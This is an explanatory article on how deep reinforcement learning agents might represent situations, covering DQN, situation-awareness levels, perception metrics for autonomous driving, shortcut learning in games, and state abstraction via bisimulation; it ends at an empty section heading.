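# How deep reinforcement learning agents represent situations, and how to test it

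## What a situation representation is

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions, guided by a numerical reward. The network takes in raw input, such as the pixels of a screen or the readings of a car's sensors, and its output determines what the program does next. A *situation representation* is activity inside the network that stands for what is going on in a scene. For example, it might represent that a pedestrian is about to step onto a crosswalk, as well as that the pedestrian and crosswalk are there. It is hard to establish whether a given network contains such a representation, because an outside observer sees only the input and what the program did.

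### An agent that learned from pixels

The deep Q-network (DQN) has all the basic parts. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

The *agent* is the program that chooses each *action*, one of the 4 to 18 moves the game allows. Its *environment* is an emulator, software that runs the original games. The emulator carries out the action and sends back a screen image, which is the agent's *observation*, and the change in the score, which is the *reward*. DQN never receives the *ground-truth state*, which is the actual condition of the game as the emulator records it, including where each object is, how it is moving, and how many lives remain.

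An observation can leave out important parts of the ground-truth state. A still from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues describe many emulator states as "perceptually aliased", meaning that the current screen alone does not reveal the current situation. They therefore treat the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the *state* from which the agent acts, though in practice they gave the network only the last four frames. In Space Invaders, the agent saw only every fourth frame, to save computing time, and the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible in those frames even though they existed in the emulator. The researchers made the lasers visible by switching to every third frame.

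A *policy* is the function by which an agent chooses actions from its observations. DQN gets its policy indirectly, through a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Future reward here means the discounted return:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

In this sum $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. Now let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest return that any policy could achieve on average after action $a$ in state $s$. It obeys the Bellman equation:

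$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$, averaged over any randomness in the outcome. During training, the network estimates $Q$ for a state, and the game advances one step. The training procedure then compares that estimate with a target based on this identity, the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference. During play, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves (5% in the tests).

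A network's *hidden layers* lie between its input and its output. DQN's input is four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Two layers of small filters slide across the images and respond to local patterns. Their results go to a layer of 256 units, and a final linear step turns those 256 numbers into one value estimate for each action. The numbers that all these intermediate units compute are the network's *hidden activity*. Because the value estimates are computed only from the 256 numbers, whatever DQN extracts from the screen to guide its next move must be present in them in some form. But none of the numbers is labelled "ball" or "danger", and the training target has no term for either. Earlier Atari programs had more help. Some received each of the console's 128 colours as a separate channel, which in many games comes close to a map of object types. DQN had to learn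 to pick out objects from greyscale pixels.

The results were uneven. DQN averaged 168 points at Breakout against an expert human's 31, but 1,705 at the submarine game Seaquest against the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak scores to games that need long-term strategy. Two years later the team had extended the method to 49 games, and Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that at Breakout the agent had learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the brick wall and send the ball through to knock out bricks from behind. The tunnel alone does not establish that the agent had grasped the situation, in which there is a gap and a ball that gets through it will go on scoring. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a DQN network trained for one game could not play another well. This is consistent with a skill tied closely to one game's images,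 but it could also be because the actions do different things in different games.

One early result concerns what happens during a game rather than the score. Mnih and colleagues plotted the value estimate over 30 frames of Seaquest. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy had gone. The estimate therefore follows events in the game, but it is a single curve that would look the same whether the network represented the torpedo being about to hit the enemy or had only learned to associate a certain patch of pixels with points.

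### Perception, comprehension, projection

Researchers who study people at work, among them pilots, anaesthetists and soldiers, had to separate similar possibilities long before DQN. Their term is *situation awareness*. National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), a chapter on modelling human behaviour for military simulations, lists many competing definitions and picks out Mica Endsley's, from 1988, as perhaps the most succinct. Endsley distinguishes three levels:

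- Level 1, *perception*, is the identification of the key elements in the environment.
- Level 2, *comprehension*, is the combination of those elements into a pattern that has a meaning for the task.
- Level 3, *projection*, is the prediction of how that pattern will develop in the near future.

The chapter describes a training simulator whose computer-controlled enemy soldiers have the first level without the second. They work from a list of the entities they have detected, each with a position and possibly a velocity, but the software has no step for inferring that several of these entities form a squad. The National Research Council judges that behaviour built on such a list has to be reflexive, and that the list may be enough for a drill in which a threat at a given spot triggers a set response but gives no basis for choosing a drill that suits the wider context. The chapter also distinguishes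 situation *awareness*, a state of knowledge, from situation *assessment*, the process that produces it.

Engineers who merge data from many sensors arrived at a similar series of levels, called the JDL model. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues explain that JDL stands for the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US government committee for defence research whose data fusion group created the model. Level 0 estimates the raw signals, and Level 1 fuses them into estimates of objects. Level 2, situation assessment, estimates how the objects are related, and Level 3 estimates their impact and future states. Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, gives scene understanding as an example of Level 2 and notes that Level 3 was first called threat assessment, a narrower term. Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, counts at least ten naming schemes in concurrent use, so what one author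 calls "Level 2" another may call "feature fusion" or "decision fusion".

In work on large language models, the nearly identical phrase "situational awareness" usually refers to what a model has learned about itself, such as that it is an AI system or that it is under test rather than in ordinary use. In Endsley's work and the JDL model, a situation is a scene in which an agent has to act. A game-playing network could represent an incoming torpedo without any information about what a neural network is, and a chatbot that correctly states that it is a language model could still misread a description of who is standing in the road.

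### When assessment and decision share one network

Andrea Salfinger's *Reinforcement Learning Meets Cognitive Situation Management* (2020) applied both ladders to deep reinforcement learning. Cognitive situation management, her own field, studies how people and machines recognise situations in complex systems and steer them towards a goal, traditionally with explicit symbolic models. She adopts Jon Barwise and John Perry's idea that a situation is a coherent part of the world that one can describe as objects and the relations between them. A situation need not include everything at a given moment, so an operator in a control room may watch several independent situations at once.

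Salfinger observes that reinforcement learning had paid little attention to where situations come from. Its mathematics starts from a given set of states. This causes no problem in a board game, where the position on the board is the state, but an agent that starts from pixels has no such set. Yet agents trained on raw input had shown what looked like strategy, in Atari games and elsewhere. Salfinger infers that their hidden layers were doing some of the work of identifying situations. Training builds whatever internal representations help the last layer choose well, and a representation of the situation would help. She calls this "implicit situation assessment" and offers it as a hypothesis.

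In a modular driving system, engineers train perception, planning and control separately, and they can read the list of objects that one module passes to the next. An *end-to-end* system combines these steps in one network and trains them together, with no intermediate output to read. Salfinger writes that only the actions are visible, so it remains unclear what abstractions the network has formed. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because DQN's value estimates are also visible and anyone with access to a network can record its hidden activity. The difficulty is interpreting these numbers. One attempt to do so is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some property of the situation from them.

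When an agent behaves badly, the merger makes it difficult to tell what went wrong. Salfinger distinguishes four sources of error. The first three follow the levels of situation awareness, and the fourth, which she calls resolution, is the decision itself.

| Source of error | What went wrong | Endsley | JDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent missed or misidentified an object | Level 1 | Levels 0 and 1 |
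| Situation assessment | It had the objects right and their relations wrong | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Projection | It wrongly anticipated how objects and relations would develop | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Decision | It had the situation right and chose the wrong action | None | None |

(In this list "situation assessment" means the second level only. Elsewhere Salfinger, like the National Research Council, uses the phrase for the whole process that comes before a decision.)

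Salfinger gives the example of a vehicle that changes lane and crashes into another. The driver may not have seen that the other car was already in the lane or, if a computer was driving, faulty sensor readings may have kept the perception module from recognising it. This is an error of perception. Alternatively, the driver may have seen the car but expected it to move over too, when it carried on straight ahead. The equivalent in an automated vehicle is a wrong prediction of the other driver's intent, which is an error of projection. Salfinger describes only these two errors, but there are others. A controller might detect the other car but misjudge the gap as wide enough, or it might judge all of this correctly and pull out anyway because its training rewarded speed too heavily. The crash, and quite possibly the recorded steering command, would be the same in each case, but the repairs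 would be very different. For example, a better camera would not fix a controller that misjudges other drivers' intentions.

### The pedestrian at the crosswalk

Salfinger's central claim is that relations distinguish one situation from another, and she argues it with the example of a vehicle approaching a crosswalk. The vehicle has to brake if a pedestrian is crossing in front of it or approaching the crosswalk, but not if the pedestrian is already leaving the crosswalk. The three cases differ in where the pedestrian is relative to the crosswalk, which belongs to Endsley's second level, and in where the pedestrian will go next, which belongs to the third. The camera or laser scanner has to detect the same objects in each case, one pedestrian and one crosswalk, so the controller could not decide whether to brake from a list of those objects alone.

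In this example, approaching and crossing are different situations that call for the same action. A network would brake in both whether or not it represented them differently, so an observer could not tell from the braking alone whether it distinguished them. Salfinger does not draw out this consequence. The distinction could matter a second later, if the approaching pedestrian stops to let the car through.

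Researchers had precise benchmarks for detecting and tracking objects, and they judged agents by reward and observed behaviour. She therefore argues that they should also examine agents' internal representations, and study whether different low-level inputs that show the same state of affairs lead to the same representation inside the policy network. For example, a pedestrian in a red coat who steps out from the left at noon and one in a grey coat who steps out from the right at dusk produce very different pixels. If the network represents the situation, its hidden activity should have something in common in both cases.

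The proposal also needs to test whether similar inputs that show different situations, such as a pedestrian at the crosswalk one step before the kerb and one step past it, lead to different representations. Otherwise, a network that produced identical hidden activity for every street scene would pass the test with the coats, even though it would be useless. The proposal also needs a criterion for when two inputs show the same situation. Formal criteria exist, based on rewards and consequences, but Salfinger gave only examples. She suggested using Endsley's levels as a rough measure and running controlled experiments like those in cognitive psychology. She thought the techniques of 2020 for explaining networks were not yet adequate, since most of them dealt with perception and highlighted the parts of an image that had influenced an output.

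### The possibility of memorisation

Salfinger allows throughout that an agent may have no such representations. An agent can earn reward without learning how a situation is put together, and it can be enough to form what she calls an "associative memory of situations and actions" that turned out well. Her appendix explains that training minimises error on a limited set of experiences, and that a large enough network can reduce this error to zero by fitting each experience individually. For example, a table could list every street scene from training with "brake" or "don't brake" next to each. It would be right about all of those scenes, but it would contain nothing about pedestrians or crosswalks and would have no entry for a new scene.

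There were reasons in 2020 to take this worry seriously. Salfinger cites studies in which agents did well in their training environments but failed after slight modifications, which she takes as a sign that they had memorised specific states. She also reports that neural networks had trouble with relations in general. On puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, the best architecture in her review got about 60% right after training on a huge number of examples, and conventional ones did poorly. That result is several years old, and the networks were not agents acting for reward, so it shows only that the worry was reasonable then.

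The brittleness is more relevant, but it has more than one possible explanation. An agent that fails when someone changes the colour of the ball may have memorised whole screens. It may equally have a sound representation of how ball, paddle and wall are related but fail to recognise the ball in its new colour, which by Salfinger's own list is an error of perception, not of situation assessment. A network could also generalise over the ball's position, after training with the ball in thousands of places, while memorising the layout of the wall, which never changed.

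## What object detection and tracking scores leave out

Perception is the only one of Salfinger's four sources of error that engineers can already measure precisely. A detector or tracker produces *perception-level outputs*, which estimate what objects are present, where they are and how they move. Engineers can score these estimates against the correct answers in public datasets. The scores are good evidence about the detector or tracker, but weaker evidence about the policy that acts on its output.

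### How the scores work

A detector draws a box around each object it finds. The usual test of a box is its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the box that a human annotator drew. This is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,G)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(P\cup G)}$$

Suppose a car seen from above takes up 4 by 2 metres, and the detector's box $P$ has the right size but sits half a metre further away than the true box $G$. The boxes share 7 square metres and together cover 9, so the IoU is 0.78. If the box is a full metre off, they share 6 and cover 10, and the IoU is 0.6. KITTI, an early driving benchmark, requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars, so the first box is a hit. The second counts as two errors, a false alarm and a missed car.

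*Average precision* (AP) turns these hits and misses into one number. The detector attaches a confidence to each box, and the scorer goes down the list from the most confident. *Precision* is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, a scene might have four objects, and a detector might return five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision at those three boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. Each correct box raises recall by 0.25, and the missed object adds nothing, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.69. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of AP over object classes, such as cars and pedestrians.

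The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which comes with a widely used driving dataset, gives half its weight to mAP. The other half depends on how closely the correct boxes match the real objects in position, size, heading, speed and a few other attributes.

A tracker also has to link the boxes over time, so that the pedestrian in one frame keeps the same label in the next. The standard measure is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

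$$\mathrm{MOTA}=1-\frac{\sum_t\left(\mathrm{FN}_t+\mathrm{FP}_t+\mathrm{IDSW}_t\right)}{\sum_t \mathrm{GT}_t}$$

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is $1 - \sum_t (\mathrm{FN}_t + \mathrm{FP}_t + \mathrm{IDSW}_t) / \sum_t \mathrm{GT}_t$, where, for each frame $t$, $\mathrm{FN}_t$ is the number of missed objects, $\mathrm{FP}_t$ the number of false alarms, $\mathrm{IDSW}_t$ the number of times the tracker swapped one object's label for another's, and $\mathrm{GT}_t$ the number of real objects. If there are four objects in each of ten frames, and the tracker makes three misses, two false alarms and one swap, MOTA is 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. The score is the same whether the three misses are of a parked car at the far end of the street or of a pedestrian in the last three frames before she steps off the kerb.

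### The case for perception scores

These scores have several advantages. Anyone who computes the IoU of two boxes gets the same number, whereas annotators could easily disagree about whether a pedestrian is "about to cross". The labels also already exist in bulk. nuScenes has 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each through Boston and Singapore, with boxes for ten classes of object twice a second. Detection also matters because a missed object can ruin any decision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) bases its score on the assumption that a car must be aware of every potentially dangerous object before it can start to avoid one. The paper adds that a good score does not guarantee a safe car, since prediction and planning matter equally.

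There is also direct evidence that higher detection scores correlate with better driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained 16 laser-based detectors, put each into the same driving system, and ran the system on 36 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They correlated each detector's scores with how the car drove. The CARLA driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

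| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | Boxes and their position, size, heading and speed | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | Boxes | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement error | Paths planned from detected and from true objects | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Final displacement error | End points of those paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

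The correlations are absolute values. There is also a strong practical argument for using the scores, since computing them took about four minutes, while testing one detector on the routes took three days.

All 16 detectors fed the same planner, a network called PlanT, which also received exact information about its lane and the traffic lights. The correlations therefore show that PlanT drives better when it gets better boxes, but not whether it makes good use of a correct box, because the planner was the same throughout. Schreier and colleagues say that using only one planner limits how far their results generalise.

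### Which errors matter for driving

The last two rows of the table belong to a different approach, which scores a detector by what its mistakes do to a plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, started it with a measure they call planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, once on the true objects $o^*$ and once on the detected ones $\hat{o}$, and measure how far the two predictions differ:

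$$\mathrm{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat{o})\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ from now, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector has a PKL of zero. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles per scene, NDS stayed roughly the same whichever five they chose, but PKL got worse when the deleted vehicles were close to the car or moving fast.

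They also showed online workers pairs of faulty detections and asked which was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL over NDS 79% of the time. The researchers picked scenes on which the two measures disagreed, so this rate does not apply to ordinary traffic, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task. A PKL value also depends on the planner used to compute it, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such values are comparable only within one planner. In the CARLA experiments, the two measures based on planned paths predicted driving less well than plain AP did. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself, but their result is a good reason not to assume that using a planner makes a measure more relevant.

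Later work has mostly kept scoring bounding boxes but changed how much each error counts. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections and scores only objects that are in view and matter for planning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each error into the braking or steering it would require. For example, one tracker reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, which they calculate would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total. On two large datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend the method for finding failures to examine more closely, and say that it does not replace *closed-loop* tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next.

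In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of the usual scores getting worse while the outcome improved. As in the example above, a box half a metre too far away has the same IoU as one half a metre too near, although only the first could make a car brake late. They therefore took SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner with a detector inside it, and trained the detector with a larger penalty for errors on the side of an object facing the car. NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5 and the tracking score from 37.0 to 36.2, but the collision rate also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%. These collisions, however, are between planned paths and recorded traffic, which can't react to the car. The detector also did improve on the researchers' own measure of overlap, which favours the near side, so perception got better in a way the standard scores don't measure.

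Better representations of the scene can greatly improve planning. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained planners so that their hidden activity came to resemble that of a large pre-trained vision network. In one planner, the accuracy of its map of the surroundings rose from 36.4 to 39.1, and its planning score on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark built from recorded drives, rose from 83.6 to 89.0. Copying a vision network with random weights lowered both numbers, so the extra training objective alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But the best result in the paper, 92.3, came from a planner with no training on labelled objects or maps. Given how well it plans, it presumably still picks out other vehicles. However, it has no trained output for boxes, so its AP can't be computed unless someone adds a probe.

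Running a detector on more of the image does not always improve driving either. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that inserts hypothetical objects into a planner's input and runs the detector only where such an object would change the plan. Over 465 simulated drives, it braked hard unnecessarily less often than any other perception system tested, including one that ran the detector on the whole image at full resolution. Preventable collisions were too rare to distinguish the systems, at two against six.

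### What a perfect track leaves open

Tracking scores concern direction of movement as well as what is where, because a track is a series of positions. If a tracker has followed the pedestrian near the crosswalk without error, anyone who reads the track can work out whether she is approaching or leaving.

A policy may not use the information its tracker provides. Two cars could have the same flawless tracker, yet one might brake for any pedestrian within ten metres of the crosswalk and the other only for those heading towards the road. Both would have a MOTA of 1, because MOTA is calculated from the tracker's boxes and the annotators' boxes, not from the car's actions. *Perception in Plan* (2025) similarly argues that extracting scene features has become reliable enough that the core difficulty in end-to-end driving is now connecting those features to the plan.

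An alternative is to score the plan itself, which researchers did for years by measuring the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. The problem persists in newer systems, for which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 (not statistically significant) between this distance and driving performance in simulation. NAVSIM's score, which checks a plan for things like collisions and progress, had a much higher correlation of 0.90, although over only eight systems. Even NAVSIM's score measures only how good the plan is, not what in the scene it depended on.

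Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tried to measure that dependence directly. The planners they study hold a separate internal vector for each perceived object. They replace one vector at a time with a neutral value and record how far the planned path moves:

$$r_i=\lVert f(Q,e)-f_{\setminus i}(Q,e)\rVert$$

Here $Q$ is the set of object vectors, $e$ is the state of the car itself, $f$ is the planner, and $f_{\setminus i}$ is the planner without object $i$. The researchers then compare $r_i$ with a physics-based rule that uses the time to a possible collision, the object's overlap with the car's path, and the object's type. On recorded drives, objects that could affect the car moved SparseDrive's plan 9.5 times as much on average as objects that could not. In individual frames, however, an irrelevant object sometimes moved the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant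 objects changed the standard distance measure by less than 0.1 metres, so that measure barely reflects whether a planner depends on the right objects.

Objects off the path can still be informative, as when cars in the next lane all brake at once, but the rule would count reliance on them as a fault. SparseDrive also learned by imitating human drivers, not from reward. Still, the experiment is the right kind of test, because it removes one object and leaves the rest of the detector's output unchanged.

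### Mistakes that begin after perception

Games offer cleaner cases because researchers can give an agent a correct description of the scene and see whether it still makes mistakes. In the board game Go, the program receives the exact position of every stone, so it has nothing to detect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to build a chain of stones that closes into a ring, called a *cyclic group*, then surrounded and captured it while KataGo failed to defend. The opponent did not play well in general. Human experts learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

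Whether a group is in danger depends on how its stones connect and what surrounds them, so this looks like an error of situation assessment. The program also searches ahead through possible moves, but the search did not prevent the error. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the cyclic attack. A network can evidently learn to handle many examples of a pattern and still fail on others.

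The platform game CoinRun is a less clear-cut example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin that gave the reward always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. A detector could have scored perfectly on every one of these frames, but its score wouldn't show whether the agent's own network represented the coin. The agent's behaviour doesn't show this either, because it would be the same in both cases. The agent may have represented the coin and pursued something else, or it may never have learned to pick out the coin, since running to the right earned just as much in training.

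In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents had learned to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignore the ball. This works in the standard game because the computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height.

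Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, measured how much this shortcut can lower agents' scores. They tested trained agents against a "lazy" opponent that stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents that received pixels had won the standard game by 21 points, but lost to the lazy opponent by about 4 on average. Agents that received only a list of the objects' positions and other properties had also won the standard game by 21, but lost to the lazy opponent by 21, the worst possible result. Agents trained on the modified game score as well as agents trained on the original, so the modified game is not harder in itself.

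The list already contained the ball's correct position, so better detection could not have helped. The problem did not show in the score against the usual opponent.

### Saliency maps

One way to investigate whether an agent uses the ball or the opponent's paddle is with a *saliency map*, which shades each part of the image according to its estimated effect on the network's output. Salfinger thought such techniques inadequate in 2020, and an experiment from the same year gives good reason to agree with her.

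Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents and found that their explanations were often subjective and hard to refute. In Breakout, for example, a map may highlight the area around the tunnel through the bricks, and a viewer may conclude that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. They moved the bricks and the tunnel within the game, and the highlighting did not reliably follow, so it seems to have depended at least partly on location. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested by changing the game.

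Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, followed that advice. They trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. One was close to the original, one added a second ball that earned no points, and one had two balls that both earned points. They used a saliency method to estimate how much the units in the last hidden layer depended on each object. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still gave it some weight. To check this, the researchers set up 100 situations where both balls arrived at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The relative weight on each ball matched the agents' tendency to go for it, and agents from the second version sometimes went for the worthless ball.

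A saliency map can correctly show which objects matter to an agent, at least in a simple game and with a behavioural check, but it shows much less about how those objects relate. Beylier and colleagues found units that responded to a ball together with a paddle, but those units could have been responding to the distance between the two, a predicted collision, or just the presence of both. Likewise, a map that highlights the pedestrian and the crosswalk could look the same whether she is arriving or leaving.

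### Removing everything except the objects

Another option is to remove distractions from the input. Blüml and colleagues' method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), finds the objects in each frame and blanks out the rest before the image reaches the network. Some versions keep each object's appearance. Others replace objects with white boxes, colour the boxes by object type, or put each type on a separate image layer.

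Across the Atari games that Blüml and colleagues tested, masked agents matched or beat agents that saw full images, and they coped much better with changes of colour. In Pong against the lazy opponent, agents with masks that kept the objects' appearance still won by 20 points, and agents with the other masks won by between 8 and 12. All of these masks showed the opponent's paddle, as did the list of objects given to the agents that lost by 21 points. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the network's small image filters, which favour things close together, such as a ball about to hit the agent's own paddle. That is plausible but hard to confirm from these results, because the agents given the list also had a different kind of network and saw two frames at a time instead of four.

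Agents coped less well with changes to a game's rules or layout. In Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, scores dropped sharply when the cars behaved differently. In River Raid, the player flies along a river between banks that the masks remove. Masked agents still scored around 8,000, about the same as agents that could see the banks. On a river with a different course, they fell below 3,000, while the agents with full images kept about 6,700. The masked agents had apparently memorised the original course. They had a clean view of every object and a normal score, so the memorisation only showed up when the river changed.

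The success in Pong is similarly ambiguous. An agent could beat the lazy opponent by keeping its paddle level with the ball or by working out where the ball will arrive. Blüml and colleagues report game scores, which don't distinguish between these strategies, and masking the input doesn't show what the hidden layers compute from the objects that remain.

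## When two inputs count as the same situation

Salfinger's proposal did not define when two inputs show the same situation, and whether a network represents situations correctly can depend on that definition. Suppose a driving network produces nearly identical hidden activity for a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk and for one already crossing it. If two inputs show the same situation whenever they call for the same action, the network represents them correctly, because the car has to brake either way. If the definition also requires that the same things happen next, the network has merged two different situations.

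For more than twenty years, reinforcement learning has had formal definitions of when two inputs count as the same situation. Their inventors mostly wanted to make large problems small enough to solve, not to test networks.

### Grouping states

The definitions apply to a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *state abstraction* is a rule that sorts the states into groups. An agent that sees only the groups must treat all states in a group the same way. If one abstraction makes every distinction that another makes, and perhaps more, the first is *finer* and the second is *coarser*. Abstractions range from a separate group for each state to a single group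 for all of them.

The crosswalk makes a small MDP with three states and two actions:

| State | Reward for driving on | Reward for braking | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 0 | 0.5 | Crossing |
| Crossing | 0 | 0.5 | Leaving |
| Leaving | 1 | 0.5 | Leaving |

The rewards are arbitrary. The pedestrian moves on at each step whatever the car does, so the best policy is to brake until she is leaving and then drive. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, this policy earns a return of 1.25 if it starts when she is approaching, 1.5 if she is crossing and 2 if she is leaving.

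Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the many existing proposals into five criteria in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. They restated the criteria and main results in a short follow-up, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman). The table applies the criteria to the crosswalk and adds their results for planning and for Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind DQN.

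| What two states must share | Approaching and crossing | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next groups, for every action | Separate | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Separate | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Separate | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Separate | Optimal | May not settle, but its preferred actions are still optimal |
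| The best action | Merged | Can go wrong | Can go wrong |

The criteria run from finest to coarsest. Grouping states by their action values is coarser than grouping them by their rewards and next groups, because a value adds up rewards from different times. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, one state earns 1 point now and nothing afterwards, and another earns only 2 points, one step later. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, every action is worth 1 in both states, so the states have the same action values even though their immediate rewards differ.

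Planning can go wrong even when every state in a group has the same best action, because earlier decisions can depend on how the states differ in value. Suppose a car at a junction can turn into a street where a pedestrian is approaching a crosswalk, or pay a toll of 0.05 and turn into one where a pedestrian is already crossing. The toll street is better, since it is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.05 = 0.7, while the other is worth 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625. A planner that has merged approaching with crossing would still brake correctly at either crosswalk, but it gives both streets the same value before the toll, so it avoids the toll and chooses the worse street.

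### Same rewards, same successors

The finest criterion in the table is *bisimulation*. Computer scientists invented it around 1980 to decide when two processes behave identically, and others later added rewards. Two states $s$ and $s'$ are *bisimilar* if they meet both of these conditions for every action $a$:

$$R(s,a)=R(s',a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(C\mid s,a)=P(C\mid s',a)\ \text{ for every group } C$$

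Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $P(C\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state belongs to group $C$. The definition is circular because the groups are made up of bisimilar states. A procedure from Givan, Dean and Greig deals with this by starting with all states in one group and splitting it repeatedly. In the crosswalk example, it first separates leaving, whose rewards differ, from approaching and crossing, whose rewards are identical. Crossing leads to leaving, which is now in another group, while approaching leads to crossing, which is in the same group. The procedure therefore splits approaching from crossing too, and then has nothing left to split.

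The condition on successors keeps the groups usable as states. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), which reports work finished in 2021, shows how an abstraction without this condition can lose the Markov property. In its example, two merged states lead to different places, so what happens next depends on which action the agent took a step earlier. The crosswalk has the same problem if approaching and crossing share a group. Whether a pedestrian is still in that group a step later depends on how long she has been there, and the group does not contain that information.

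Bisimulation is also very strict, because it requires probabilities to match exactly. Suppose a hesitant pedestrian approaches, then steps onto the road 80% of the time and otherwise turns back, which for the car amounts to leaving. She isn't bisimilar to the pedestrian who always crosses, and she wouldn't be even if the figure were 99.9%. Real probabilities are usually estimates, so a tiny measurement error could split a group. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, make a similar criticism of all exact abstractions, which leave an agent nothing to group in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike, as is surely the case with street scenes.

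### The bisimulation metric

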